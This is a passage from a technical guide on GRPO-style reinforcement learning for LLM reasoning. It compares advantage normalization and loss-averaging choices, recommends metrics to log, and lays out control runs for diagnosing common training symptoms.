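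Before training, passing Group A's rewards (two 1s and six 0s) and Group B's to the library's advantage function, with a length score weighted at 0.1, shows which divisor it uses. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives about +1.73 or +1.62 for a correct answer in Group A and about ±1.5 at the two ends of Group B. Without division, the values are +0.75 and ±0.044. GDPO gives ±0.15 in Group B before its batch step. Comparing the weight per token of two correct responses, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 3,000, shows whether the library uses per-response averaging. The weights differ by a factor of three if it does and are equal under the other rules.

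### Testing the choices one at a time

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared many of these choices in a single codebase. They trained base and aligned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters; the aligned models had already gone through further training. Each training set had 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems. They sampled eight responses per question, limited each response to about 8,000 tokens in most runs, and used only an accuracy reward.

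| Choice | Where they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation from the group, from the batch, or no normalization | base models, rewards of 0 and 1 | the group version was the most stable and accurate; the batch version sometimes collapsed |
| The batch version again | base models, rewards of −1 and 1 | it improved the policy substantially |
| Keeping or dropping the standard deviation | easy and hard questions | dropping it helped on easy questions and made little difference on hard ones |
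| Group mean with the group's or the batch's standard deviation | base models | the batch's standard deviation did better |
| Token-level or per-response averaging | 8B, base and aligned | token-level did better on the base model, per-response on the aligned model for most datasets |
| Leaving truncated responses out of the loss | 8B, base and aligned | it helped with short and medium-length reasoning but little with long reasoning |
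| Upper clipping limit above 1.2 | all four models | it helped the aligned models but did little for the base models or hurt them |

The reported difference between reward scales is hard to accept as it stands, because changing the scores from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 leaves the advantages the same under the printed formula. Either the code does something the formula omits, or the difference came from chance. The published configuration has a single random seed, and the shaded bands in the plots show fluctuation within each smoothed curve rather than variation between runs.

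The result from dropping the standard deviation fits the arithmetic better, because the standard deviation soon shrank on easy questions but stayed high on hard ones.

Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined the group mean, the batch's standard deviation and token-level averaging into a method called Lite PPO. On the base models, it beat both GRPO and DAPO, which collapsed on the smaller model soon after peaking. The researchers suggest that using the batch's standard deviation helps by making gradients smaller. If so, a lower learning rate might have helped GRPO in the same way, and a GRPO run at a lower rate would have tested this. They also warn that other model families may behave differently.

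Other projects partly support the combination. Magistral had already used all three parts. Bian and colleagues found that a batch-wide divisor prevented a sharp drop in reward, though in a setting where correct answers were scarce. Huang and colleagues' final scores only loosely fit the split in averaging between base and aligned models. Lite PPO has no dynamic sampling, and Lian got the best DAPO results with dynamic sampling turned off. Lian also found that larger groups made training more stable and accurate.

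For a base model with answers that a rule can check, a reasonable first configuration is therefore:

- an accuracy reward of 1 or 0 from a lenient parser, with a format bonus of about 0.1 if the application needs the format
- the group's mean, the batch's standard deviation and token-level averaging
- no language or length reward until the logs show a need for one
- no group filter until unanimous groups take up a large share of the samples.

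TRL uses this averaging by default, and `scale_rewards="batch"` sets the divisor. For a model that already reasons well, per-response averaging is worth testing in a comparison run.

### What to log

The total reward can rise while the model gets worse. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book's first checks for this problem are the separate reward components and the model's behaviour. For the rewards covered here, the following measurements are worth logging at every step.

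Each reward should be monitored separately, before weighting. TRL logs the mean and standard deviation of every reward function. Strict and lenient accuracy should also be logged separately, because comparing them shows how much of a gain comes only from formatting.

**The share of unanimous groups** is useful to log, split into all correct and all wrong. TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` is not a substitute. Hugging Face describes it as the share of samples whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, but this is true only without auxiliary rewards. With a length reward, the metric is zero if every group contains responses of different lengths, even when all groups are unanimous.

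**The auxiliary share of the advantage variance.** For an added reward with score $s$ and weight $w$, the code computes the part of each advantage that comes from it and compares that part with the whole:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_i A_i\,A_i^{\text{aux}}}{\sum_i A_i^2},\qquad A_i^{\text{aux}}=\frac{w\,(s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s))}{\text{divisor}}$$

The mean is over the group, and the sums are over all responses in the batch. The shares of all the rewards, including accuracy, add up to 1. A negative share means that the reward tends to move opposite to the total. For a gated or multiplied reward, whatever remains after subtracting the accuracy reward from the total can count as auxiliary.

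Suppose half the groups in a batch are evenly split between correct and incorrect answers and the other half are all correct. Every group has the response lengths of Group B, and the length weight is 0.1. If length is unrelated to correctness, the length reward supplies 50% of the advantage variance under GRPO but only 0.7% with a batch-wide divisor, a difference that a plot of the raw rewards would not show. Removing the all-correct groups under GRPO lowers the share to 0.3%.

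**Response length** is worth tracking separately for correct and wrong answers, along with the share of truncated responses. TRL logs the truncated share and the overall lengths, but not the split. A custom reward function can log it through the `log_metric` argument, since it receives both the responses and the reference answers. The training questions that remain unsolved get harder over time, so the same split on a fixed set of test questions is needed to show whether answers to the same questions are changing.

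A person also needs to read some of the saved responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues found weak models that stated the correct answer and then kept writing aimlessly until they hit the token limit. The checker still gave these responses full marks, so someone would notice the problem only by reading them or by looking at the length and truncation figures.

### Four symptoms and their control runs

A control run should start from a checkpoint saved before the symptom appeared and change only one setting, keeping the same questions and number of sampled responses. The unchanged run should also be repeated. Lee and colleagues' two runs without a penalty on wrong answers ended about 25 percentage points apart. With only one run of each kind, a difference that large could be mistaken for the effect of the changed setting.

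The test set also has to be large enough. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the comparison used 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 independent questions and about 2 with 500.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Single change | Result that supports the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers lengthen while accuracy stalls | per-response averaging weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer | token-level averaging | wrong answers to the same test questions stop lengthening |
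| Responses shrink and accuracy falls | dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the length reward in all-correct groups | the batch's standard deviation, with the same length weight | length and accuracy both hold up better |
| Format is perfect but accuracy is flat | most groups have no correct answer, so the policy could learn only format | training questions that the policy answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time | accuracy on the unchanged test set rises |
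| Language score rises but the text is still mixed | the detector gives one label to a long text | a line-by-line language score with the same weight | a second detector and human readers find less mixing |

**Wrong answers get longer.** The defaults in TRL and verl already average the loss over all tokens, so per-response averaging can't explain the growth in a run that uses them. Other possible causes include a higher token limit or harder remaining questions. Token-level averaging is a better control than Dr. GRPO's constant because the constant also shrinks the whole update. In Group A, it would divide the summed loss by 64,000 instead of 28,000.

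**Responses shrink.** The length reward is a plausible cause only if the auxiliary share is high. Cutting its weight from 0.1 to 0.01 is a poor control, because normalization cancels the weight in the groups that cause the shrinking. If the batch-wide divisor doesn't help, the next run should remove the length reward. In *Think Right* (2025), an initial experiment that favoured shorter responses drastically reduced both length and accuracy. The final method applies the length reward only to correct answers and compares each response's length with lengths for questions of similar difficulty. Responses longer than the median get a small fixed bonus, so slightly longer reasoning still earns something. This reward is gentler, but switching to it changes too many things at once to identify the cause.

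**Accuracy stays flat.** Removing the format reward would test nothing, because every response already earns it. The log of all-wrong groups is the first thing to check. If few groups are all wrong, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the answer checker or in what the reward measures. *Nautile-370M* reports that 1,200 training steps made the output format consistent but raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by only 0.98 percentage points. The paper concludes that learning the format and learning to reason are largely separate at this model size. But the reward came from a judge model's ratings, not a check of the answer, so supporting that conclusion would require a run with an accuracy reward on the same questions.

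**The text is still mixed.** Rescoring saved responses line by line takes little effort and shows whether the detector is missing the mixing. *Magistral*'s check can also miss mixing because it gives the entire chain of thought a single label. If the line-by-line score is low while the original score is high, the control run can show whether the new score fixes the training. If the reward also includes a judge like M-Thinker's, a separate run without it would test whether the comparison with English solutions causes the model to use English.
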